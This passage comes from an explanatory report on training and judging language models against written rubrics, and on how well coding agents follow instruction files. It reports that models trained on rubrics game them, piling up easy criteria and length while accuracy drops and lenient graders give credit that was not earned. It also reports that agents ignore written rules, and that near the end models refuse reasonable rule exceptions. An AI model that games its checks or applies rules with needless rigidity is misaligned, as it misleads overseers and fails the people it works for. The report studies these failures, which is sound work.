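The study also reports that a judge model built with expert guidance did much better than two AI coding agents that wrote their own criteria without it. In identifying bad sources, the guided judge's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was .79, against .30 and .03 for the unguided agents. But the expert labels followed Forum AI's definition of a bad source, which the unguided agents were not given, so part of the gap must come from knowing the definition rather than from deeper expertise. Even the guided judge ranked whole answers by source quality in an order that correlated with the experts'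 ranking at only .37. This is a company's own study of a method it is promoting, and independent researchers have not yet repeated it.

Goldfarb and colleagues draw support from the finding, dating to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954, that mechanical rules often outperform unstructured clinical judgement. They take it to suggest that expertise is most reliable when people translate it into explicit procedures. That is a reasonable conclusion about accuracy, but an accurate procedure may not reflect how any particular expert judges.

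Forum AI designed its interviews to keep individual experts' personal views out of the standards, and when reasonable experts still disagree after discussion, a majority vote decides. This makes sense for a public evaluation of news answers, which would lose credibility if it reflected one person's politics. The editor could ask herself the same interview questions about briefings she has accepted and rejected, but she should keep the answers that other editors would vote down.

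## Experiments that train models on written rubrics

The argument that pursuing an incomplete checklist can lower quality has so far rested mostly on proofs, invented examples and analogies with human workers. Machine-learning researchers can test it more directly by training a language model to score well on written criteria and then checking what happened to the qualities the criteria leave out. These experiments can also separate a grader's mistakes from gaps in the rules, which is hard to do with a handful of briefings.

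### How the training works

Rubric-based reinforcement learning starts with a set of questions and a rubric for each one. The model writes several answers to a question without seeing the rubric (16 answers in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues). A grader marks each answer, and the checklist score becomes the answer's reward. The training algorithm then makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Most of the studies in this section use an algorithm called GRPO, which calculates how strongly to reinforce answer $i$ as

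$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the answers to the same question. If four answers score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, their values of $A$ are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training reinforces everything in the last answer, including faults that no criterion mentions. If the grader mistakenly gave that answer 0.4 points too many, its correct score would be 0.3, which is below average, so training would reinforce an answer it should discourage.

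### The case for training on rubrics

Rubrics provide a reward for tasks such as giving medical advice, where no program can check the answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on checklists drawn from its instructions. The model improved on all five of their benchmarks, including a six-point gain on one test of following instructions. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues compared training on rubrics with training on a judge model's single overall rating. They reported relative gains of up to about 30% from rubrics on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

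Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) also compared the two kinds of reward in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They used AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model. The untrained model won 30.0% of comparisons, the model trained on overall ratings 42.2%, and the model trained on human-written rubrics 46.4%. After a correction for length, the rubric-trained model won 28.0% and the untrained model 28.2%, so the judge's bias toward longer answers may explain the whole gain on this benchmark. On graduate-level science questions with fixed answers, accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

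The evidence from writing tasks is more favourable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained small models in four fields. In writing, training on rubrics raised one model's score on a writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6, and two judge models given no rubric almost never preferred the untrained model's answers. The appropriateness of the answers, measured on separate criteria, rose by 16.0 points in writing but fell by 7.1 in dialogue, 11.2 in science and 28.9 in medicine. It is still unclear why writing improved. The editor's briefings are writing, but a reader acts on them, as with medical advice.

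### When the grader makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the trained models' answers against the same rubrics. Because the rubrics were the same, a gap between the training grader's score and the panel's score reflects the grading, not an omission from the rubrics.

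Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine by the end of training, and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. These figures are conservative because one lenient panel member was enough to keep credit from counting as mistaken.

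The mistakes also affected performance on HealthBench. The model trained under the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained under the strong grader had reached 0.316 by step 450. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, got better marks from the panel when they trained under the weak grader. Their share of unearned credit still started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

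The weak grader had not looked especially bad before training. On a separate set of answers that medical experts had marked pass or fail, it scored 76.3 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. The strong grader scored 80.2, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. A difference of about four points on ordinary answers was followed by a much larger difference after training. This makes sense if training favours the answers on which a grader is too lenient. The editor could miss the same weakness in a judge model by testing it only on briefings that nobody has optimised against it.

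Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases the grader credited an answer that met only part of the criterion, and in 35% it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or the right topic in place of the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

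A test by Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, suggests that some graders hardly check for the required content. They took 1,000 answers that a grader had passed and had a model delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still passed the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the model deleted only generic statements, the graders passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but that would explain the result only if most of them were. In one example, a criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives, and the grader gives credit to an answer that only notes that guidelines vary by region.

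Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability the same model assigns to those answers without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. Under the weak grader, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising to the end. Across the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at between .91 and .97. But because its standard is the rubric itself, it is suited to detecting a failure to learn the rubric, not an omission from it.

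### When the rubric leaves something out

Omissions from a rubric can do harm even when the grader applies it well. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the one trained under the strong grader. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Both ways of judging produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, while the opposite happened on eight. The same three models made both sets of judgements, so differences in the judges' ability cannot explain the reversal.

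The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this pattern to the rubrics, which put 90.2% of their weight on including something and only 8.6% on avoiding something. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

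A model can earn credit on inclusion criteria by adding sentences, but any claim it adds may be false. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that met more inclusion criteria were longer and contained more false claims. The proportion of false claims did not rise with the number of criteria met, so the model may have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. Those errors can still harm a reader who acts on them.

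This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on rubrics with more avoidance criteria to see whether the decline disappeared. On HealthBench, which has a more balanced rubric with 22.5% of its weight on avoidance, overall quality declined by only 0.24 points. They regard this as consistent with their account. But they tested the same model, which had trained on the lopsided rubrics, and the judges did not see the HealthBench rubric, so its balance could not have affected their ratings. The smaller decline more likely reflects the different questions.

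The judges without the rubric were also models. Their instructions listed five qualities to look for, including conciseness, and told them to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they drew the judges' attention to the faults that training had produced. Human readers might have minded the length less. Each configuration was trained only once, so the size of the effect could differ in another run.

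Comparing the four main runs gives a rough idea of how much the grader contributed to the decline in quality. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The decline was less than half as large under the strong grader in both fields. The remaining decline probably comes from omissions and mistakes that the strong grader still made.

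### When easy points make up for a serious failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same kind of reversal to a different cause, the way training combines the criteria into one reward. In a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water may earn as much as the right decision about going to hospital, and it is much easier to produce. In one test, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One criterion prohibits burying the advice to seek care in the text, which was also the fault in the editor's briefing.

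The incentive exists before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about as much. An answer could lose its most important advice and still score higher by mentioning one more item.

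The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $\tilde{w}_k$ is their total weight. If an answer meets three of the four equally weighted criteria in a group, a weighted sum gives it three-quarters of the points, while the grouped score gives it none. Meeting the easy criteria therefore adds little to the grouped score until the model can also meet the hard ones. If the model meets each of the other three criteria independently half the time, learning to meet the fourth adds an average of one-eighth of the group's weight, compared with a quarter under the weighted sum. If it meets each of the others 90% of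 the time, learning the fourth adds about 73% of the group's weight.

Training on the weighted sum cut the small model's score on physicians' separate criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording raised the score to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Having the grader read the whole checklist and give one score raised it to 36.7, and the full method, which groups the criteria and rewrites each group as a single description, raised it to 36.8. Making the answers 42% shorter gave 27.1, and changing the weights gave 25.3, so neither length alone nor badly chosen weights explain the decline.

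These results show that aggregation matters, but they do not rule out omission. The physicians' criteria measured things that the training rubric did not require, such as putting urgent advice where the reader will see it. Changing the aggregation reduced the harm, but most of the loss remained. The full method also adds to each group a clause that describes a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care, which amounts to writing down a missing standard. However, removing these clauses lowered the score by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

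In the study, training the same model to imitate example answers, with no rubric score as a reward, raised its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 66.3. On HealthBench it did about as well as the full grouping method, but its score on a medical examination fell from 65.2 to 59.5. The model apparently learned something about a good answer from the examples that it did not learn from a sum of criteria.

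### Remedies during training

Some remedies keep the criteria but make them harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hide a random part of each rubric at every training step. A model might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because a generic criterion rewards good organisation. With dropout, the summary earns that credit only on steps when the criterion isn't hidden. To track quality, they used a stronger judge with separate criteria on other questions. With about half the criteria hidden, their largest model averaged 30.1 on medical questions late in training, compared with 28.2 without dropout, and 57.4 on science questions, compared with 50.4.

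Dropout helps by slowing the decline. Without it, the model had earlier peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, so stopping training at the right moment would have given a better model than dropout did late in training. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and training hides each with probability 0.5, all three are hidden only one time in eight. Hiding them as a block removes the requirement half the time, which improved the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

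Dropout mainly reduces the credit that a lenient grader gives by mistake. It only hides existing criteria, so it cannot supply one that nobody wrote. If training hid a different selection of the editor's five rules at each step, the remaining rules would still not mention the decisive finding. The stronger judge also worked from written criteria, so the study provides little evidence about qualities that neither set of criteria covers.

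Fan and Yoon address the grader's mistakes more directly. Their grader gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. They also revise loose wording. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Compared with ordinary rubric training, the method raised accuracy on questions about medical research by 6 to 20 points and scores on the hard part of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2. But revisions must preserve the original requirement, so the method is not designed to add missing requirements.

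Rezaei and colleagues add criteria to the rubric during training. At each training step, a second model compares eight pairs of answers, one in each pair from the current model and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into about eight new criteria. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% with the original human-written rubrics to 55.0% with the added criteria, and the length-corrected rate rose from 28.0% to 30.4%. Using the same general requirements for every question gave a lower raw win rate, 44.4%, but about the same length-corrected rate as the added criteria.

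They motivate the method with an upper bound on how far training on the written criteria can depart from training on the full standard:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le c\,\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update that the full standard would produce, $g_R$ is the update from the written rubric, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the unwritten criteria. The factor $c$ depends on the model. Writing down one heavily weighted criterion therefore tightens the bound more than writing down several minor ones. The result assumes that the full standard is a weighted sum. The editor's ban on hidden findings works more like a veto, so it would need a very large weight. The bound would then guarantee little until someone added that rule to the rubric.

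Comparing answers can also miss a fault that they share. The instructions require every new criterion to come from one of the two answers, so if both briefings buried the January trial, the comparison may not reveal it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately look for faults before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that passes every criterion, and another confirms that the answer has a serious defect. A third must then revise the rubric so that the bad answer fails, without spoiling the other criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

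When tested on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, the rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so longer lists do not explain the improvement. Models trained on these rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%.

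| Remedy | Grader error | Aggregation | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding random criteria | Partly | No | No |
| Requiring the content and support for it | Yes, in part | No | No |
| Crediting groups of criteria | Little | Partly | Only through added failure clauses |
| Adding criteria during training | Little | No | Partly |
| Attacking and repairing the rubric | Loose wording only | No | Partly |

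No remedy is marked "yes" for omission because models determine which faults count. A model can identify the error in an answer that places Paris in Asia, an example from the work on attacking rubrics, but it is much less likely to infer that this editor dislikes rhetorical questions.

### An agent that only reads the rules

An agent can meet far more criteria when it reads them than when it has to learn them from rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt and told it to follow the criteria closely. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. Training under the weak grader without showing the rubric never brought the medical score above 0.38. If the editor's agent behaves similarly, it can easily score high on her five rules, but that score is little evidence of how well it does anything else.

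The experiment scored those answers only against the rubric, so it does not show whether they also became longer and less accurate, as the trained model's answers did. This is the main uncertainty in applying the training results to her agent. She could investigate it with a blind comparison like the one described earlier, between briefings written with and without her instruction file.

An agent that only reads the rules is under less pressure than one trained on them, because no score feeds back into its work. Rules about what to avoid may also work better in a prompt, because an agent that reads a prohibition does not need to discover it through rewards. In training, these rules had little weight and the model made no progress on them.

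Other differences make the comparison uncertain in both directions. The medical rubrics had about 26 criteria each, written for one question, whereas the editor applies the same five rules to every briefing. Reused rules would be easier to exploit in training because one trick could earn credit every time. The experiments also used much smaller models than current commercial agents and measured general quality, not fidelity to one person. An agent that understands her rules better may follow their intention more often, or it may find more convincing ways to satisfy only the wording.

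Fan and Yoon's deletion test needs no training. The editor could remove the counter-arguments from ten briefings that passed her fourth rule and have the judge model score them again. If most still pass, she should rewrite the rule or change the grader before she worries about missing rules. Hiding rules from the agent would be pointless, since it would not know about them. Grouping the rules could help if she uses the score to choose among drafts, because keeping to the word limit would no longer make up for a missing source.

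The attack on the rubric transfers best to the editor's case, provided she decides for herself what counts as a defect. She could ask a second model for a briefing that passes all five rules but would mislead the transport office. That model might produce something like the buried briefing before her agent does. She should ask for complete briefings, not just a list of possible faults, because the method gained much less from descriptions alone. If she wants to reject a briefing that passes every rule, she can add a rule or keep the briefing as an example.

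## Coding agents judged by written rules and by human reviewers

Models met far more criteria when Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt, but those models only had to answer a question. A coding agent has to follow its instruction file throughout a long task. Software projects are a good place to study how well agents do this, because the instruction file, the agent's changes and the maintainers' decisions to accept or reject them are often public. Researchers can sometimes use these records to tell whether an agent broke a written rule or fell short of an unwritten standard.

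### How much of a file a program can check

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, matched 621 versions of instruction files with the 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made under them in 268 repositories. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. The researchers checked an instruction automatically only if it stated its demand directly, asked for a concrete action and would leave a visible result in the changed files. For each of these, a model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers kept a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it.

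| Stage | Instructions left | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 | 100% |
| Stated directly | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Asks for a concrete action | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Leaves a visible result | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| Has an accepted script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Has at least one relevant commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

The researchers obtained scripts for 62.9% of the instructions that seemed checkable, but for only 27.7% of all candidate instructions. An average file held 24 candidates, so a score based on these scripts would cover six or seven of them.

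Even the model's figure of 44.0% is probably too high. When a researcher checked a sample by hand, only 27.7% of the genuine instructions left a visible result. Of 94 accepted scripts that a researcher inspected, 67 correctly implemented their instruction. However, a fairly small model wrote the scripts, and a stronger one might turn more rules into checks.

A concrete instruction can be impossible to check from the finished work. For example, the files do not show whether the agent followed an instruction to run the linter, a program that flags style errors. This helps explain how Zarzycki could find so few vague directives while Voria and colleagues could check so few directives. A person who runs her own agent may be able to check more, because the agent's command log would show whether it ran the linter.

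The checkable rules are also an uneven sample. The researchers obtained scripts for 75.6% of the qualifying rules about configuration but only 48.5% of those about security. A project that scored its agent with these scripts would unintentionally give security less weight than it has in the project's own file.

### How often agents follow the rules

On average, agents complied with a rule in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few rules were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time.

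There is little evidence on each rule. The median rule had only three relevant commits, and 26.3% of rules had just one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But chance alone cannot explain why so many rules were always or never followed. If agents followed every rule on a random 60% of commits, a rule with five commits would have a rate of 0% or 100% about 9% of the time. In fact, 86.2% of rules with at least five commits had a rate of 0% or 100%.

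Faulty scripts could explain part of the 37.3% figure. The most common fault was requiring the exact file name or value that an instruction gave only as an example. Such a script can fail an agent on every commit even if the agent follows the instruction. If half of the faulty scripts did this, they would account for about 14 of the 37.3 percentage points. Other errors favoured the agents. Most scripts passed commits that gave them nothing to check, and some of these passes probably remain even though the researchers excluded commits with the wrong file types. The 37.3% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of rules that agents ignore.

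Mean compliance was 66.0% for GitHub's Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI's Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained when Voria and colleagues kept only rules with more commits behind them, but its lead over Codex, for which they had just 117 rules, did not. Because the agents worked in different projects under different rules, the figures don't reliably show which agent follows rules best.

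### Wording, length and position

An experiment can hold the rule constant. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks from ten repositories. It required the comment "# @tracked" below the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. The researchers wrote it in four ways that demand the same thing, and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment. The table gives the percentage of compliant sessions:

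| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Order with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Condition ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify… without") | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Rewording the rule raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 17.3% to 71.6%, although the developer's standard did not change and her written rules would have been no more complete. The two open models did badly with every wording, but they ran in a different program from the Claude models, which may explain their results.

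Most directives in Zarzycki's census came without a reason, but adding one does not reliably improve compliance. When a reason was added, compliance did not change with Opus 5, fell by about 22 percentage points with Sonnet 5 and rose by about 14 with gpt-oss-120b. The reason given was that an audit system used the comment, which does not help an agent work out how to apply the rule. A reason that explains a rule's purpose, such as that the editor's readers have five minutes, might still help.

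Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence for each style, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentences rather than the styles. They still advise developers to avoid conditional wording, which did worse than both kinds of order with all three models whose results varied significantly. The editor's rule against hiding the decisive finding is a prohibition. She could also write it as an order to state that finding in the first two sentences, and test both versions on the same ten assignments.

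An agent may fail to follow some rules however she words them. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an evaluation in which four models never complied with project rules that required them to turn down a contribution, even when the prompt included the rules' exact text. An agent might similarly fail to follow a rule to decline an assignment if it can find no primary sources.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used almost the same comment to test advice about how to lay out a file. The study covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions and measured compliance function by function. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. Moving the rule from the top of a 250-line file to the bottom lowered compliance from 67.7% to 61.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Splitting the instructions across several files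 had no detectable effect either.

In some sessions a second file banned comments of this kind. Compliance with the original rule was 64.1% with the ban and 63.7% without it. Under the ban, every function that satisfied one file broke the other, so no agent could have fully complied with both. Someone who saw only the combined score might blame the agent for a contradiction in her own rules.

The task made a much larger difference than the layout. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. In the component files for an analytics page, 98% of the first three functions complied, compared with 66% of the next twelve and 14% of those after that. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data, and it was not the same on every task, so it needs an independent test. If briefings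 show a similar decline, the editor should check the sources for the last few figures more carefully than those for the first.

The two experiments also count compliance differently, which matters for rules that say "every". Suppose the editor's agent gives each figure a primary source 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. Its compliance with her second rule would be 98% if counted by figure, but only about 78% if counted by briefing, with twelve figures in each ($0.98^{12} \approx 0.78$).

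### Whether instruction files improve results

An agent might follow a file's rules without doing the job any better. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four pairings of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 repositories, with and without the developers' instruction files. These files improved the success rate by 2.4% on average, while files written by a language model lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant. Instruction files raised the cost by more than 20%, partly because the agents followed the instructions and therefore tested and explored more.

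Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same on 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The experiment was so small that it would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Khatri also looked at attempts that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not information about the project. One agent, for example, built a whole optimisation step correctly except for a bug.

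Both studies measured success by whether the agent's code passed tests that the agent could not see. Such tests mainly check whether the code works, but many rules in instruction files are about how developers want it written. An agent could follow every naming convention in a project without passing any more tests. The results are therefore a reason to doubt that instruction files make agents more capable, but they do not show whether agents with a file produce work closer to what its author wants.

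Khatri found one sign that a project's file might change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt. The developers presumably wanted this reduction, but the success rate did not change. The observation comes from a handful of tasks in one project, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

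### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

Human reviewers can judge what tests leave out. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, first compared human review with test results in August 2025. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its work passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. They estimated that the four passing attempts would need 26 minutes of repairs on average, while the original tasks had taken human developers about 1.3 hours.

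Four passing attempts is a small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests. METR did not tell them who had written each change. All the AI changes in the main analysis had passed the tests, but by METR's estimate the maintainers would reject about half of them, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing.

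For that adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Success rates were 35 percentage points higher by the tests than by the maintainers' verdicts before the adjustment, and about 24 points higher after it.

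The 68% is similar to a self-agreement rate for a whole project, though someone else may have made the original decision and the project's standards may have changed since. If METR had not included human-written changes, it would have blamed the agents for rejections that human work would also have received. The editor can do the same by taking a few old briefings she accepted from her human writers, removing the names, and mixing them into the agent's work. If she now rejects a third of the old briefings, the agent's rejection rate needs the same kind of correction.

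Each agent had a single attempt, which put it at a disadvantage to human contributors, who usually revise after comments. But METR also made the review easier by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though they would normally require tests. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and current agents may well do better.

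### Expectations that the projects had written down

These results don't show how many rejections came from unwritten standards. Maintainers in the 2026 review could attribute a rejection to faulty core functionality, damage to other code, or poor code quality. Poor quality included both verbose code, which a project may never have written a rule against, and departures from the project's standards, which were probably written down. METR's chart also has a category of "undocumented failures", but those are rejections with no recorded reason.

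The 2025 review allows a rough sorting, because METR published the prompt and listed the faults in the four attempts that passed the tests. The last column is an inference from those descriptions:

| Fault | Attempts, out of 4 | Had someone written the expectation down? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests | 4 | In part: the prompt told the agent to test its solution |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 3 | Probably, in the project's own standards |
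| Linting, formatting or typing errors | 3 | Yes: the prompt told the agent to run the linting steps |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 | Probably only in part |
| Faulty core functionality | 1 | Yes, in the task, but the tests missed the fault |

On this reading, several faults occurred because the agent didn't follow its written rules. The linting errors are the clearest case. The agent had instructions to run a program that could have found them, so a longer list of rules would not have helped.

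Other faults look more like gaps in the rules. In one task, the agent wrote a working function for cutting up text, but it did not use the project's existing function for counting characters, and it added redundant checks. If the project had no rule about reusing its own functions, a maintainer could easily write one. In another task, the agent's function returned the list it had worked through, while the human version returned nothing. The instructions did not specify what to return and no test covered it, so even METR's reviewer could not tell from the task which version was right.

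The 2026 review is also limited as evidence about instruction files. According to Khatri, none of the repositories in SWE-bench maintains an AGENTS.md file, so the agents had none to follow. The rejections show that tests omit much of what maintainers care about, but a good instruction file might have prevented some of the rejections if the agents had followed it.

### What reviewers miss

Maintainers also accept work that would have failed a simple measurement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes meant to make software run faster. Of the 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, 18 met their criterion for a real improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Of the 28 merged fixes whose tests they examined, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the fix had worked. The researchers detected no link between including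 a test and getting a fix merged. The editor can make the same mistake when she accepts a briefing without opening its sources.

Merge rates also need care because they may partly reflect who has permission to approve changes. In the same study, projects merged 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of the humans'. But someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' fixes and 35% of the humans', so much of the difference may come from people merging their own work.

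### Sorting the editor's rejections

An agent's briefing can be rejected because it breaks a written rule or because it fails a standard that was never written down. Suppose the editor rejects 40 of 100 briefings. She notes her reason for each rejection before looking at her rules, then finds that 24 of the briefings broke a written rule and 16 broke none. Even if the agent had followed every rule, she would still have rejected at least those 16, because her rules don't cover what was wrong with them. To address those problems, she needs to add a rule or an example.

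More rules would not help much with the other 24. If the agent keeps ignoring the instruction to give every figure a primary source, she can reword it, or have a script send back any briefing that contains a figure without a link. Until she has tried this, she should not assume the agent will follow a rule just because it is in the file.

Her score also has to show how many of the rules it covers. A script can find figures without links, but it cannot tell whether a linked source is primary. Editorial rules are probably harder to script than programming rules, so the share she can check this way may be even smaller than the 27.7% in software projects. A judge model could grade the remaining rules, though such models make errors. If she relies on scripts alone and only the word limit is fully checkable, the buried briefing scores 100%. Reporting "one of five rules checked, and met" would make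 it much harder to mistake that score for her approval.

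## Testing an agent on new cases the rules do not settle

An agent that has only the editor's written rules would handle most briefings the same way as one that has her standards, so most briefings reveal little about which kind of agent she has. The two differ in open cases, which the written rules do not settle. The editor can collect such cases, decide them herself and count how often the agent makes the same choice.

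### Five kinds of open case

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules silent | The transport office asks whether to buy forty buses, and the agent finds that leasing would be cheaper. No rule covers advice the client did not ask for. |
| Rules in conflict | A tram scheme faces nine serious counter-arguments, and listing them all takes the briefing past 800 words. |
| Rules met, purpose defeated | The first sentence concludes that the purchase "may merit consideration in suitable conditions". The conclusion is in the right place, but the reader still can't decide. |
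| A rule rightly broken | The ministry has withdrawn the report behind a key accident figure. The briefing cites a newspaper that printed the table, and explains why. |
| A pair differing in one unlisted feature | Two briefings are identical except that one opens with a rhetorical question. |

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the principles that developers use to train language models conflict or do not clearly apply. In these cases, an annotator, human or machine, has discretion in judging which of two answers is better. In one example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An annotator may want the answer to be accurate, to refer the user to an expert and to reduce anxiety. The annotator's choice depends on how they rank these aims.

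That ranking may exist only in her choices. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes that annotators who repeatedly favour helpfulness over a competing principle give it priority in practice, even if the official list does not rank the two. The editor's five rules form ten pairs, and she has probably never ranked the two rules in any pair. But a single verdict on the tram briefing would not settle how the word limit ranks against the counter-arguments, because she might insist on all nine if they concerned fatal accidents but accept the best four if they concerned delays.

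*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared 303 people with 13 language models on rules that people rightly break. In one scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and sets a limit of $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this version, 92.3% would buy it. In another, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, but a customer's shirt arrived torn. Here 72.7% would accept the return. The models mostly refused in both scenarios.

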